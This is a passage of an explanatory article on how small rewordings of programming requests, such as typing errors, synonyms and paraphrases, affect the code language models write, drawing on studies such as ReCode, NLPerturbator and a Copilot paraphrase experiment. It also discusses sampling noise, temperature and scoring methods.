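# How small rewordings of a programming request change the code that language models write, compared with human developers

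## What counts as a small rewording, and how its effect is measured

Large language models learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Because much of that text is code, they can also write a program from a description in ordinary English, called a specification. Two people will rarely phrase a specification the same way. To measure how much the phrasing affects the code, researchers make a small, deliberate edit to a request (a perturbation) and compare the programs the model writes from the two versions. Human developers also work from written specifications, so researchers can run similar experiments with them.

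What an edit does to the meaning matters more than its size. Take the request "return the largest even number in a list" and four edited versions of it:

| Edit | Edited request | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "find the biggest even number in a list and return it" | A program that behaves as before |
| Typing error | "retrun the largest evne number in a list" | A program that behaves as before |
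| Detail removed | "return the even number in a list" | A question, or a choice that the model states openly |
| Condition reversed | "return the largest number in a list that is not even" | A different program, which returns the largest odd number |

The paraphrase and the typing error are rewordings because they change the phrasing but keep the meaning, so a good programmer would write an equivalent program for each. Reversing the condition changes the meaning, so a program that still returns the largest even number is wrong.

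Deletions are harder to interpret than other edits because they can change the task. If "largest" is deleted from "return the largest even number in a list", the request becomes ambiguous, because the list [2, 8, 9] contains two even numbers and the text doesn't specify which to return. If "even" is deleted instead, the request becomes "return the largest number in a list", which is complete and gives no sign that a word is missing. A program that returns 9 is correct for this edited request but fails the tests for the original, so a lower score after such an edit is not evidence of fragility.

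Edits meant to preserve a request's meaning sometimes change it. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses more than 30 kinds of automatic edit intended to keep the meaning, covering the written description, the function's name, and the syntax and layout of any code already in the request. In one sample task, "find all words which are at least 4 characters long in a string", the typing-error edit produces "ar leasy 4 characters", which is still easy to read. The synonym edit turns "string" into "chain" and "are" into "equal", so a reader has to guess the meaning. Five human annotators compared 150 edited requests with their originals, and a majority judged the meaning exactly preserved in 90% of the pairs. That is a good rate for automatic edits, but in the other 10%, a different program might be a reasonable response to the new wording.

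### From a request to a scored program

A model writes code one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around the model then picks one, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the same question can get different answers because the pick is normally a random draw from those probabilities.

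Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. In the standard formula, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 0.69 and 0.31 at a temperature of 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches one.

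Rewording a request changes the probabilities the model assigns to tokens from the first step. When two continuations are almost equally likely, even a tiny change can alter which one ranks higher. Every token influences all later ones, so a different early token can lead to a different program.

Researchers then run the finished program on hidden tests. A test for the example task might call the function on [3, 8, 5, 2] and require the answer 8. HumanEval, a widely used benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems, has about nine tests per problem, and a program normally has to pass all of them to count as correct. The tests check only how the program behaves, and only on inputs the test writers thought of.

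### Different text, different behaviour, lost correctness

Two programs for the example task can differ in text, behaviour or correctness. They differ only in text if one uses a loop and the other a single line, but both return the same answer for every list. They differ in behaviour if, given a list with no even numbers, one returns an empty value and the other stops with an error. Neither is wrong, because the request didn't specify what to do in that case. A program is incorrect only if it breaks a requirement, for instance by returning the last even number in the list instead of the largest.

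A large difference in text can be harmless. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, repeatedly asked models for the same data structure, a kind of priority queue, at temperature zero. In Python, Mistral Medium produced 50 different texts in 50 runs, and all 50 passed the tests that the model had written alongside them, though this is a lenient check. Claude Opus 4.6 produced six different versions in ten runs of the same task in Rust. They differed in variable names, structure and comments, but every version passed all 28 tests in the request. Mistral Medium's 50 Rust programs also all differed from one another, but only 31 compiled.

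Conversely, a tiny difference in a program's text can make the program wrong. Wang and colleagues show a case in which the model InCoder-6B was asked for a function that checks whether all the numbers in a list are different. It solved the original request, but after a paraphrase its one-line answer contained "not equal" instead of "equal", so the function returned the opposite of the correct answer on every input. That change would barely affect a measure of textual similarity.

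### Pass rate, robust pass rate and relative drop

The pass rate, or pass@1, is the share of tasks for which one generated program passes the hidden tests. Researchers often generate several programs per task to estimate it. If n is the number of programs for a task and c the number that pass, the general formula is

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that at least one of k programs, drawn from the n, is correct. With k = 1 it reduces to the average of c/n.

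ReCode extends the formula to perturbed requests. For each task the researchers make s edited versions and generate n programs for each version. They then line the programs up in n rounds, one program per version in each round, and count the rounds in which all s programs pass. Call that count r. Then

robust pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)]

relative drop = (pass@k − robust pass@k) / pass@k

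When the model writes one program per version, the robust pass rate is the share of tasks it solves under every version. Another measure in the framework counts changes both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. These measures are still used. For example, Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, applied the robust pass rate to a system that translates C programs into Rust.

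CodeGen-16B-mono, the largest model in the 2022 experiments, solved 50 of the 164 HumanEval problems in their original wording, a pass rate of 30.5%. When the descriptions were edited, it solved 21 problems every time, across five random versions of each of ten kinds of edit. That is a robust pass rate of 12.8%, a relative drop of 58%. The two-way measure also counts gains, which the relative drop leaves out. Fifty-eight problems changed status, and the model had originally solved only 50, so it must have failed at least eight as written and solved them after an edit. These gains suggest that the model was near the limit of its ability, where small changes in wording can help or hurt, rather than simply being hurt by bad wording.

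### How much of a difference chance alone produces

Sampling noise alone can look like an effect of rewording. Suppose a model solves a certain task 60% of the time, whatever the wording. If a researcher generates one program from each of two wordings, the chance that exactly one passes is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. With one program from each of five wordings, the chance that all five pass is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8%. A benchmark full of such tasks would show a pass rate of 60%, a robust pass rate of 8% and a relative drop of 87%, even though rewording has no effect on the model.

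In real benchmarks, chance differences between samples lower the robust pass rate less than this because tasks differ in difficulty. If the model always solved six tasks in ten and never solved the other four, the pass rate would again be 60%, but two samples for the same task would always both pass or both fail, so the robust pass rate would stay at 60%. The average pass rate is the same in both situations, but rerunning the unchanged request can distinguish them.

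*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports such reruns on a large scale for coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit a code repository over many steps. Each of twelve agent configurations ran ten times on each of 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, for a total of 60,000 runs. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run but only 15.5% in all of five attempts, a relative drop of 55% with no change in wording. A stronger agent fell from 63.5% to 49.1%, a drop of 23%. If every task had been equally hard, the all-five figures would have been about 0.5% and 10%, so these agents fall between the two imaginary extremes. Any robust pass rate over five wordings therefore needs to be reported with the all-five pass rate for a single, unchanged wording.

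A pass rate averaged over a whole benchmark varies less than the result on a single task, but it is still noisy. For two independent pass rates near 60% on 164 tasks, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 164, or about 5 percentage points, so a gap must reach roughly 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual level. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds the same 11-point threshold for HumanEval with pass rates near 50%. Wang also shows that comparing results task by task, instead of comparing two totals, lowers the threshold for a typical pair of models to about 8 points, and that averaging several programs per task as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. These figures are for pairs of models, but two wordings of one benchmark also share their tasks, so the same reductions should be possible.

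There is no equivalent with people because, as Wang points out, a person cannot forget an earlier attempt and start afresh. Experiments on developers therefore usually have to give different wordings to different people, and differences in skill between those people add variation to the results, as sampling noise does for models.

### Measured noise in generated code

Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, sent the same request five times for each of 829 programming tasks, mainly to GPT-3.5. They compared the five programs as text, as structure (the tree of loops, conditions and calls that a program forms) and by their test outputs. At temperature 1, 47.56% of HumanEval tasks had no test on which all five programs gave the same output. This is a strict measure, because one differing program is enough to break the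 agreement. Two programs from the same task agreed on 67% of test outputs on average. On 39.63% of HumanEval tasks, one of the five programs passed every test and another passed none.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the noise in newer systems varies a good deal. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the score of a single run over all 500 tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. They estimate that detecting a true improvement of 2 points takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. An improvement of 10 points may show up in a single run.

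More recent measurements still find variation between identical runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave six combinations of agent and model the same task, improving a program that predicts flight delays, 52 times each. Runs of a single combination typically varied more than the six averages differed from one another. In comparisons based on three runs each, the weaker combination came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and extend web applications, reports three full runs for several models. The standard deviation of the overall grade was only 0.004 for Claude Fable 5, but about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but a sixfold difference between current models means that a noise figure measured on one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

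### What temperature zero settles

Many experiments on rewording avoid repeated sampling by setting the temperature to zero. ReCode did so, generating one program per request. This setting removes the random draw, the largest source of noise, and makes a difference in results between two wordings easier to attribute to the wording. It also takes less compute than repeated sampling.

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the noise. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, 18.29% of HumanEval tasks still had no test on which all five programs gave the same output. One reason is that providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch, which varies with load, affects how the hardware carries out and rounds its arithmetic. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes the Thinking Machines researchers' conclusion that this variation is the main cause. A tiny rounding difference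 usually has no effect, but it can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such flip in full. The task was to add a method to a class in Django, a Python web framework. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B with the same prompt at temperature zero began with 93 identical tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. A coding agent that works through thousands of tokens has many more places where this can happen than a model writing a ten-line function.

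Even on perfectly repeatable hardware, a test at temperature zero shows only the model's most likely path, so it can exaggerate small effects and miss large ones. The output may flip from right to wrong when a rewording lowers the probability of a correct start from 51% to 49%, yet stay the same when the probability falls from 95% to 55%. Repeated samples at an ordinary temperature would measure both shifts correctly. Results at zero may also be a poor guide to how the model performs in normal use. One of the agents in the 60,000 runs solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

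Some newer models no longer let users control the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 has no such option, and ran the model three times instead. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Rerunning such models is the only way to measure the noise in their output.

A sound design therefore starts by repeating the original request. *Code Roulette* (2025) first generates several programs from the unedited request and uses their spread as the baseline for later comparisons. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34% of the variance in models' output to reruns alone, and warns that studies with a single sample can mistake this variance for an effect of the prompt. Its tasks were creative, so the percentages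 do not transfer to code, but single-sample studies of code can make the same mistake.

Experiments that add a particular label or purpose to a request need neutral paraphrases as a second baseline, because any edit might change the output. *Compared to What?* (2026), which also did not study code, compared targeted edits with both reruns and these paraphrases. Of the 14 effects that were distinguishable from reruns, 12 were not distinguishable from paraphrases. The two tests used different statistics, which may explain some of the drop. Even so, an effect is hard to attribute to a specific phrase until someone has compared it with the effect of an arbitrary rephrasing.

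### When the scoring method creates the difference

Some reported sensitivity to wording comes from the way researchers score the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates that varied the instructions around each question but not the question itself. A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a science test ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model compared the written answers with the key instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005, because this method recognized correct answers that the first had missed.

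None of the six benchmarks involved code, but MATH, a set of mathematics problems, is scored much like code. Its ordinary scoring software checks whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent, just as hidden tests check a program's behavior rather than its wording. On MATH, the ordinary scoring and the model judge agreed, and accuracy was steady across templates under both. The argument therefore does little to weaken results based on tests. It applies most strongly to studies that compare generated code with a reference text.

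The steady accuracy on MATH also hid changes on individual problems. Human annotators graded the answers to 50 of the problems under all 12 templates, and only 68% of those problems had answers that were all right or all wrong. On the other 16, correctness varied with the template or with remaining noise at temperature zero, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. A steady average is therefore more reassuring for someone choosing a model than for a developer with one task to finish.

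Testing can also produce differences that don't come from the logic of the code. A script has to extract the program from the model's reply before the program can be run, and a reworded request may change the reply's layout. In Jacopin's experiments, a faulty extraction script lowered the measured share of correct results from 100% to 88%. Some programs in those experiments had correct logic but failed tests because they printed an object in a slightly different format. Two or three such mismatches in 64 tests were enough to fail a whole file, even though it passed 95 to 97% of them.

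## GitHub Copilot and reworded descriptions of 892 Java methods

GitHub Copilot suggests code inside a developer's editor. Its early versions ran on Codex, an OpenAI language model, and could write a whole function from its first line and a comment describing it. In *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques* (2023), Mastropaolo, Pascarella and colleagues asked whether two developers who described the same function in different words would get the same code. They had Copilot write 892 Java methods (functions that belong to a class) from their original descriptions and again from paraphrases. Paraphrases that the researchers wrote by hand changed the code for 408 methods, or 46%. The abstract also reports an effect on correctness of "±28%", but that percentage is a share of only 136 methods.

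### Where the methods and paraphrases came from

To select the methods, the researchers started with 1,401 Java repositories on GitHub that had at least 300 commits, 50 contributors and 25 stars, to filter out personal and toy projects. Of these, 214 used a standard build tool and compiled without errors. The researchers then kept only methods whose existing tests ran at least 75% of their statements and whose documentation comment opened with a sentence of at least ten tokens. The final 892 methods came from 33 projects and had a median length of 92 code tokens.

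That opening sentence served as the original description. Its author wrote it for people reading finished code, so it may leave out details needed to write the method from scratch.

Four of the researchers divided the methods among themselves and wrote one paraphrase of each description, looking at both the description and the real code. They generated more paraphrases with PEGASUS, a language model trained to summarize and then adapted to paraphrase, and with translation pivoting, which uses a translation service to translate a sentence into French and back into English. Two researchers independently judged whether each automatic paraphrase kept the meaning, and a third settled their disagreements.

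They accepted 666 paraphrases from PEGASUS and 688 from translation, each about three quarters of the 892 descriptions. PEGASUS almost always produced a new sentence, but a quarter of those sentences had a different meaning. Translation produced no usable new sentence for 100 methods, but 87% of the sentences it changed kept their meaning.

### What Copilot saw

Copilot had no public programming interface at the time, so a script operated the editor as a developer would. The script opened the Java file with the method's body removed and its comment replaced by one of the descriptions. It then placed the cursor between the braces, pressed return and waited up to 20 seconds for a suggestion. If Copilot suggested more than one method, the researchers kept the first valid one.

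The method's name, parameters and return type stayed the same throughout. In one setting Copilot also had all the code before and after the method, and in the other it had only the code before it. The findings were similar in both settings, and the published figures are for the first.

This context limits how much the description can affect the generated code. The paper's example is a method called getEmbeddings, in a class that already contains a list called embeddings. Copilot could probably write that method from its name alone. A 46% rate of change is surprisingly high, given that a paraphrase altered only one sentence in a whole file.

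### What the 46% and the 28% are shares of

With the original descriptions, Copilot wrote 112 methods that passed all their tests, 652 that failed at least one, and 96 that were not valid Java. It suggested nothing for the other 32. With the handwritten paraphrases, 122 methods passed all their tests, so the pass rate rose slightly, from 12.6% to 13.7%.

Copilot solved 136 methods with at least one of the two wordings. It solved 98 of them with both wordings and 38 with only one (14 with the original and 24 with the paraphrase).

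| What the figure counts | Count | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different code after the paraphrase | 408 | All 892 methods | 46% |
| Passing code from only one of the two wordings | 38 | The 136 methods solved with at least one wording | 28% |
| The same 38 methods | 38 | All 892 methods | 4% |
| Passing code from the original but not the paraphrase | 14 | The 112 methods solved with the original | 12.5% |

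The pass rate differed by only about one percentage point between the two wordings, and even that difference could be due to chance. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 14 would turn up about one time in seven. "±28%" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that rewording could raise or lower the pass rate by 28%. The 4% figure also has a weakness, because Copilot failed 756 of the 892 methods with both wordings. Most of the tasks were too hard or too vaguely described for Copilot to solve, so rewording them could not turn a success into a failure.

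In *Piloting Copilot and Codex*, Döderlein, Khelladi and colleagues (2022) gave Copilot a HumanEval problem in Python. The function takes two positive numbers and returns the largest even number in the range between them, or −1 if there is none. From the original description, Copilot wrote a function that returned the smallest even number instead, so for 12 and 15 it would return 12 rather than 14. When the researchers added a sentence at the end asking for a quick algorithm, Copilot wrote a correct function, although the sentence gave no new information about what the function should return.

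### Is a different method a worse method?

The change in code usually didn't affect the test result. The result depended on the wording for 38 methods, which must all be among the 408 whose code changed, because identical code passes or fails the same tests. For the other 370 of those 408 methods (91%), Copilot's code either passed with both wordings or failed with both.

In half of the 408 cases, turning one version of the code into the other meant changing about 30% or more of the tokens. The number of changed tokens doesn't measure how much the code's behavior changed.

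Mastropaolo and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing Copilot's code with the developers' own. One developer's method checks whether an item is in a list before removing it. Copilot's version skips the check, which is harmless because Java's remove operation does nothing when the item is absent. The two methods behave identically but score only 0.45 out of 1 on CodeBLEU, a similarity measure that combines overlapping tokens with program structure. Another developer's method shifts the two-dimensional coordinates of a molecule's atoms. Copilot's version also shifts their three-dimensional coordinates, but it passes every test because none of them checks for the extra behavior.

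Short descriptions also allow more than one reasonable program, and two human developers given the same sentence would often write different methods. The experiment had no human group, so the 46% is not evidence that Copilot was less consistent than people.

### The missing reruns

The researchers made at most 6,934 requests, one for each description in each of the two settings, so they did not repeat any wording within a setting. Some of the 408 changes may therefore be sampling noise, but the data are not enough to tell how many.

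Copilot's output varied between identical requests. *From Copilot to Pilot* (2023) warns of this, and Moradi Dakhel, Majdinasab and colleagues (2022) measured it in *GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer*. They gave Copilot the same prompt three times for each of a set of classic algorithms and data structures, collecting up to ten suggestions each time. Copilot solved 18 problems at least once, but the same correct solution appeared in all three attempts for only seven of them, even though the comparison ignored variable names. When they repeated the exercise 30 days later, the share of correct suggestions for one sorting algorithm had fallen from 100% to zero.

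Those figures can't simply be subtracted from the 46%, because an update to Copilot may explain some of the change over 30 days, and a list of ten suggestions may vary more than the single suggestion that appears in the editor. Knowing Copilot's default temperature would help to settle this, but Döderlein and colleagues note that it was not public.

The correctness figures are compatible with wording having no effect. Suppose that, whatever the wording, Copilot always solves 79 of the methods, solves another 76 half the time, and never solves the remaining 737. On average, each wording would then produce 117 passing methods, with both wordings succeeding on 98 and exactly one succeeding on 38. In the real experiment, the two wordings produced 112 and 122 passing methods, with the same 98 and 38. I chose the numbers in the example to fit these results, so the match doesn't prove that random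 variation in Copilot's output caused them.

Translation changed far fewer words than PEGASUS or rewriting by hand, but the code still changed for 328 of 688 Java methods (48%), compared with 49% for PEGASUS and 46% for the handwritten versions. If the amount of rewording were driving the changes, translation should have caused fewer of them. The similar rates could mean that many of the changes were random variation between runs, or that the model was so evenly split between alternatives that almost any edit could change its output. Only reruns could distinguish the two explanations.

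Leaving out reruns was common at the time. Ouyang and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on generating code with language models and found that only 21.1% accounted for variation between runs. Mastropaolo's doctoral dissertation, *Exploring the Usage of Pre-trained Models for Code-related Tasks* (2024), presents the Copilot results again without adding reruns. In *Code Roulette*, rerunning the same wording at temperature zero produced nearly identical code.

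### How well the researchers checked the meaning

The best-known figures come from the handwritten paraphrases, which were checked the least. Each one depended on the judgment of the single researcher who wrote it. Two people reviewed every automatic paraphrase, and they disagreed on 12% of those from PEGASUS and 17% of the translations, so judging equivalence was not trivial. The researchers who wrote paraphrases by hand averaged seven years of Java experience, but they could see the finished code. They could easily have carried a detail from it into the new description and made the task easier, which might account for some of the 24 methods that Copilot solved only from the paraphrase.

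Poor checking is unlikely to explain the 46%, because the reviewed automatic paraphrases changed the code at least as often. It is a bigger concern for the 28%, which the researchers calculated only for the handwritten set.

Many of the rewordings were also large. Among the 408 handwritten paraphrases that led to different code, half changed more than 70% of the words, although the dissertation's abstract describes "minor changes to the prompt". The translated sentences are a better test of light rewording.

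### What remains useful

*Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of empirical studies, lists the experiment with the recommendation that developers rephrase a description when Copilot performs badly. The data only weakly support this advice. Of the 780 methods that Copilot failed to solve from the original description, it solved 24 (3%) from the handwritten paraphrase, and it might have solved as many if given the original description again.

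Newer versions have long since replaced the Codex-based Copilot. By 2025, *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs* was testing Copilot running on Claude and ChatGPT models, so the product's name no longer identifies a particular model. The percentages for the Codex-based version are therefore weak evidence of how current tools respond to rewording.

The design is still worth copying. It uses real methods with thorough tests, keeps the surrounding code fixed, and draws paraphrases from several sources. It also counts methods gained and lost separately. The pass rate alone would have hidden the 14 losses, because it rose slightly. A repeat on a current model would need to add the missing reruns and have a second person check the handwritten paraphrases without seeing the code.

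## Typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases in programming tasks

The Copilot experiment compared whole paraphrases, so it couldn't separate the effect of a misspelled word from that of a synonym or a new sentence structure. Later experiments made one kind of edit at a time. In *NLPerturbator*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) tested six models on 18 kinds of edit that programmers consider realistic. The pass rate fell by about one percentage point on average. The figures in the paper's abstract, "up to 21.2%, and 4.8% to 6.1% on average", are larger because the first is the worst single result and the other two describe only one kind of edit.

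A tiny change in wording can still break an individual program. One HumanEval problem is to count the distinct characters in a string, "regardless of case". The model StarCoder solved the original version, but when the researchers repeated the word "it" in the description, its new program left out the conversion to lower case, so it would count six characters in "xyzXYZ" instead of three.

### Which edits are realistic?

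Many earlier robustness tests changed letters at random, which can produce text that no user would type. To find more realistic edits, Chen and colleagues collected 43 papers on the robustness of language models, and two members of the team drew up a list of 25 kinds of variation. The team then asked software professionals and researchers whether each kind could occur in a real request for code. Of the 57 people who replied, the team counted only the 52 who had used a language model to write code.

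Eighteen kinds of rewording stayed on the list because "yes" was the most common answer. Synonyms had the most support, at 96.2%, while repeated words and swapped neighboring words had exactly 50%. Respondents rejected the other seven, including a stray web address, a random symbol in the middle of a word, and three ways of scrambling a word's letters. More than 70% of respondents considered the random symbols and the scrambling unrealistic, although earlier robustness tests had used them.

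Most respondents (45 of 52) also thought several kinds of typing error could occur in the same request. The researchers therefore added the three combinations people named most often. Each pairs a keyboard slip with an extra space, a repeated letter or a missing letter.

The researchers surveyed people on how plausible they found the variations, but did not count how often each one occurs in real requests. Their overall averages give a swapped pair of words the same weight as a keyboard slip, although keyboard slips are probably far more common.

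### Making and repairing the edits

A program applied 18 kinds of edit, and three combinations of them, to all 164 HumanEval problems and to 427 problems from MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. It changed only the English description in each problem and produced about 12,400 edited requests.

Two researchers read every edited request, checked whether the edit was of the intended kind and whether the result looked natural, and rewrote by hand any request that failed either check. Synonyms needed the most repair. Only 21.3% of the automatic synonym edits to HumanEval looked natural, partly because the software ignored context. In one problem about odd numbers, it replaced "odd" with "queer". The paraphrasing tool often barely changed the sentence, and only 51.2% of its HumanEval outputs counted as real paraphrases.

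These failure rates are a reason to distrust experiments that use automatic synonyms without checking them, since a phrase such as "queer numbers" could reasonably mislead a model. The checks in *NLPerturbator* also have a gap, because neither directly assessed whether the meaning had stayed the same. One of the sample edits turns "if numbers are sorted in ascending order" into "if numbers sort in ascending order", which a human reader might also find unclear.

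### Average losses and the worst case

The six models were InCoder, Code Llama, CodeGeeX2, CodeGen2.5, StarCoder and WizardCoder. All are open models. StarCoder has 15.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the others have 6 to 7 billion. Each model wrote 15 programs per request at a temperature of 0.2. The table shows the six models' average pass rate for selected edits.

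| Edit | Example | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Write a function to find" | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| Instruction turned into a question | "Can you print even numbers" | 30.3% | 44.2% |
| Keyboard slip | "Writr a function" | 30.1% | 45.7% |
| Space inside a word | "Write a func tion" | 30.0% | 46.6% |
| Sentence rephrased | "Given a list of numbers, print" | 30.0% | 46.4% |
| Active and passive exchanged | "if numbers sort" | 31.7% | 45.3% |
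| Synonym | "locate" for "find" | 31.2% | 46.3% |
| "The" or "a" dropped | "reverse string" | 31.2% | 47.0% |
| Extra capital letter | "WRite a function" | 31.5% | 47.1% |
| Average of all 21 edits | | 30.9% | 46.2% |

The synonym row shows averages calculated from the six models' individual scores, because the averages printed in the paper, 18.3% and 27.7%, must be misprints. Five of the six models scored above 29% on HumanEval with that edit. Synonyms are among the milder edits, but the printed averages would make them look by far the most damaging.

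On MBPP, turning the instruction into a question lowered pass rates more than any other edit. The abstract's 4.8% and 6.1% are the relative drops for this edit on HumanEval and MBPP. The 21.2% comes from the same edit on MBPP, where InCoder's pass rate fell from 19.7% to 15.6%. InCoder was the weakest of the six models, so a loss of about four points was a large share of its score. Across all edits and models, the relative drop was 2.8% on HumanEval and 1.9% on MBPP.

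Pass rates fell by 0.9 percentage points on both HumanEval and MBPP. The relative drop is larger on HumanEval only because its original pass rate was lower. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that HumanEval is affected more because its descriptions are longer, averaging 47 words against 18 for MBPP.

The ranking of edits by harm is not very consistent between HumanEval and MBPP. Switching between active and passive voice was the least harmful edit on HumanEval and the second most harmful on MBPP. Inserting spaces inside words tied for the worst result on HumanEval but lowered the score by only half a point on MBPP. Keyboard slips were among the more harmful single edits on both benchmarks.

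One possible reason polite questions make the code worse is that most of these models learned mainly to continue existing code, where comments rarely begin with "Can you write". WizardCoder was also trained to follow written instructions, and it handled questions best. Its pass rate rose by 0.1 points on HumanEval and fell by 1.0 on MBPP, while the other five models lost between 0.7 and 4.1 points. But this is only one model, and it still made mistakes. It produced a correct function for checking whether a number is odd when asked to "write" one, but swapped the true and false answers when the request began "Can you write". If this explanation is right, the rewording should affect current chat models less, because they were trained on vast numbers of questions.

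### Is a one-point loss real?

Chen and colleagues did not report separate reruns of the original requests, so the noise has to be estimated. With 15 programs for each of 164 problems, the standard error of the difference between two HumanEval pass rates is at most about 1.3 points for a typical model in the experiment. A half-point fall for one model and one edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit had an effect.

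The overall pattern is harder to explain by chance. Of the 252 combinations of model, benchmark and edit, the pass rate fell in 214, rose in 29 and stayed the same in nine. These comparisons are not independent, because all 21 edits for a given model and benchmark are compared with the same original score. If that score was high by chance, every edit would look harmful. But each of the 12 original scores is higher than the average for its edited versions. If the edits had no effect, this would happen about once in 4,000 experiments. The edits therefore probably do lower the pass rate, though the average loss is small.

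This result contrasts with the 58% relative drop that ReCode measured for CodeGen-16B-mono, but the two studies used different models and edits, and they also counted failures differently. ReCode counted a problem as lost if the model failed any one of 50 edited versions, whereas Chen and colleagues averaged over versions, so gains cancelled losses. Suppose a model solves a problem as written and then has a 3% chance of failing each edited version. Its average pass rate falls by 3%, but it passes all 50 versions only 22% of the time (0.97 to the 50th power), a relative drop of 78%. The average is more useful for predicting how one ordinary request will fare, while the robust pass rate is more useful for finding out whether any of many phrasings will cause trouble.

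### Do reworded benchmarks change which model is best?

Benchmarks normally use one wording per problem, so a model could lead partly because that wording suits it. Based on the individual scores in *NLPerturbator*, this seems to matter only when the models are close. On HumanEval's original wording, CodeGeeX2, CodeGen2.5 and StarCoder scored 33.2%, 33.4% and 33.9%. With the instructions turned into questions, CodeGeeX2 moved from last to first, at 31.4%, and CodeGen2.5 dropped to last, at 30.2%. On MBPP, WizardCoder led StarCoder by 1.1 points with the original wording but fell behind it on three of the 21 edits.

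WizardCoder, which led by ten points on HumanEval, stayed first there after every edit, and InCoder always came last on both benchmarks. Sampling new programs from the original wording could also have reversed the closest results, so these reversals are not clear evidence that particular models do better with particular phrasings. A one-point lead is therefore a weak reason to choose a model.

### How far the code moves as edits accumulate

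Chen and colleagues tested each edit mostly at one strength. *Code Roulette* increases the strength in steps, from an untouched request to one in which every character or word is eligible for replacement. It tests typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases on four newer models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

At each step, a model wrote five programs, and the researchers compared each one with each of five programs written from the original request. They measured similarity by comparing the programs' syntax trees, which represent how statements and expressions are nested. Scores range from 0 for completely different trees to 1 for identical trees. The researchers did not test whether the programs worked.

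Typing errors changed the code most. Similarity fell steeply until about 60% of the characters were wrong, when the request was practically unreadable, and then leveled off at around 0.3. Synonyms had a milder effect. Similarity dropped sharply when the first 10% of words changed, then declined slowly. It ended just under 0.5 for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and never fell below 0.6 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With paraphrases, similarity also dropped clearly at the lowest level of paraphrasing and then declined gradually.

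The rates for typing errors and synonyms are not directly comparable, though, because typing errors are measured per character and synonyms per word. If 10% of characters are wrong, about 41% of five-letter words contain at least one error. A 10% rate of typing errors therefore alters many more words than a 10% rate of synonyms.

The sharp first drop may also be partly due to the researchers setting the temperature to zero, which can exaggerate the effect of a small edit. The slow decline that follows fits this explanation, since a steady loss of understanding would make the later edits matter more. Rerunning the tests at an ordinary temperature would show how much of the drop remains.

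Even at zero, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3 Haiku varied more between runs of the same request than Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, whose outputs had a similarity of about 0.9.

How much the code changed depended heavily on the kind of task. The researchers used 20 well-known problems from LeetCode (a website for practicing programming), 20 problems that LeetCode published in March 2025 (after the models' training data ended), and 22 tasks they wrote themselves. Code for the old LeetCode problems changed the least at every level of editing, probably because the models had seen the problems in training and could recognize them from a few remaining words. On the new LeetCode problems, similarity stayed above 0.5 until more than half of the request had changed.

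The researchers' own tasks, which included simulations, games and small applications, gave much less stable code. Programs from reruns of the unchanged request had a similarity of only about 0.7, and changing 10% of the text lowered it to below 0.5. These tasks were deliberately open-ended, so many different programs would have been acceptable. The edits might explain the drop of roughly 0.2, while the gap between 0.7 and a perfect score of 1 comes from the task and the model.

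Models may therefore look steadier on familiar problems than they would on new ones. HumanEval and MBPP have been public for years, so the one-point average loss in *NLPerturbator* could underestimate the loss on unfamiliar tasks. *Code Roulette* can't settle this because it measures the code's structure, not its correctness. It argues that structure also matters because a team has to read and maintain whatever the model writes. That argument is reasonable for a long-lived project but weak for a ten-line function that someone will use once.

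### The smallest edit that changes a Java program

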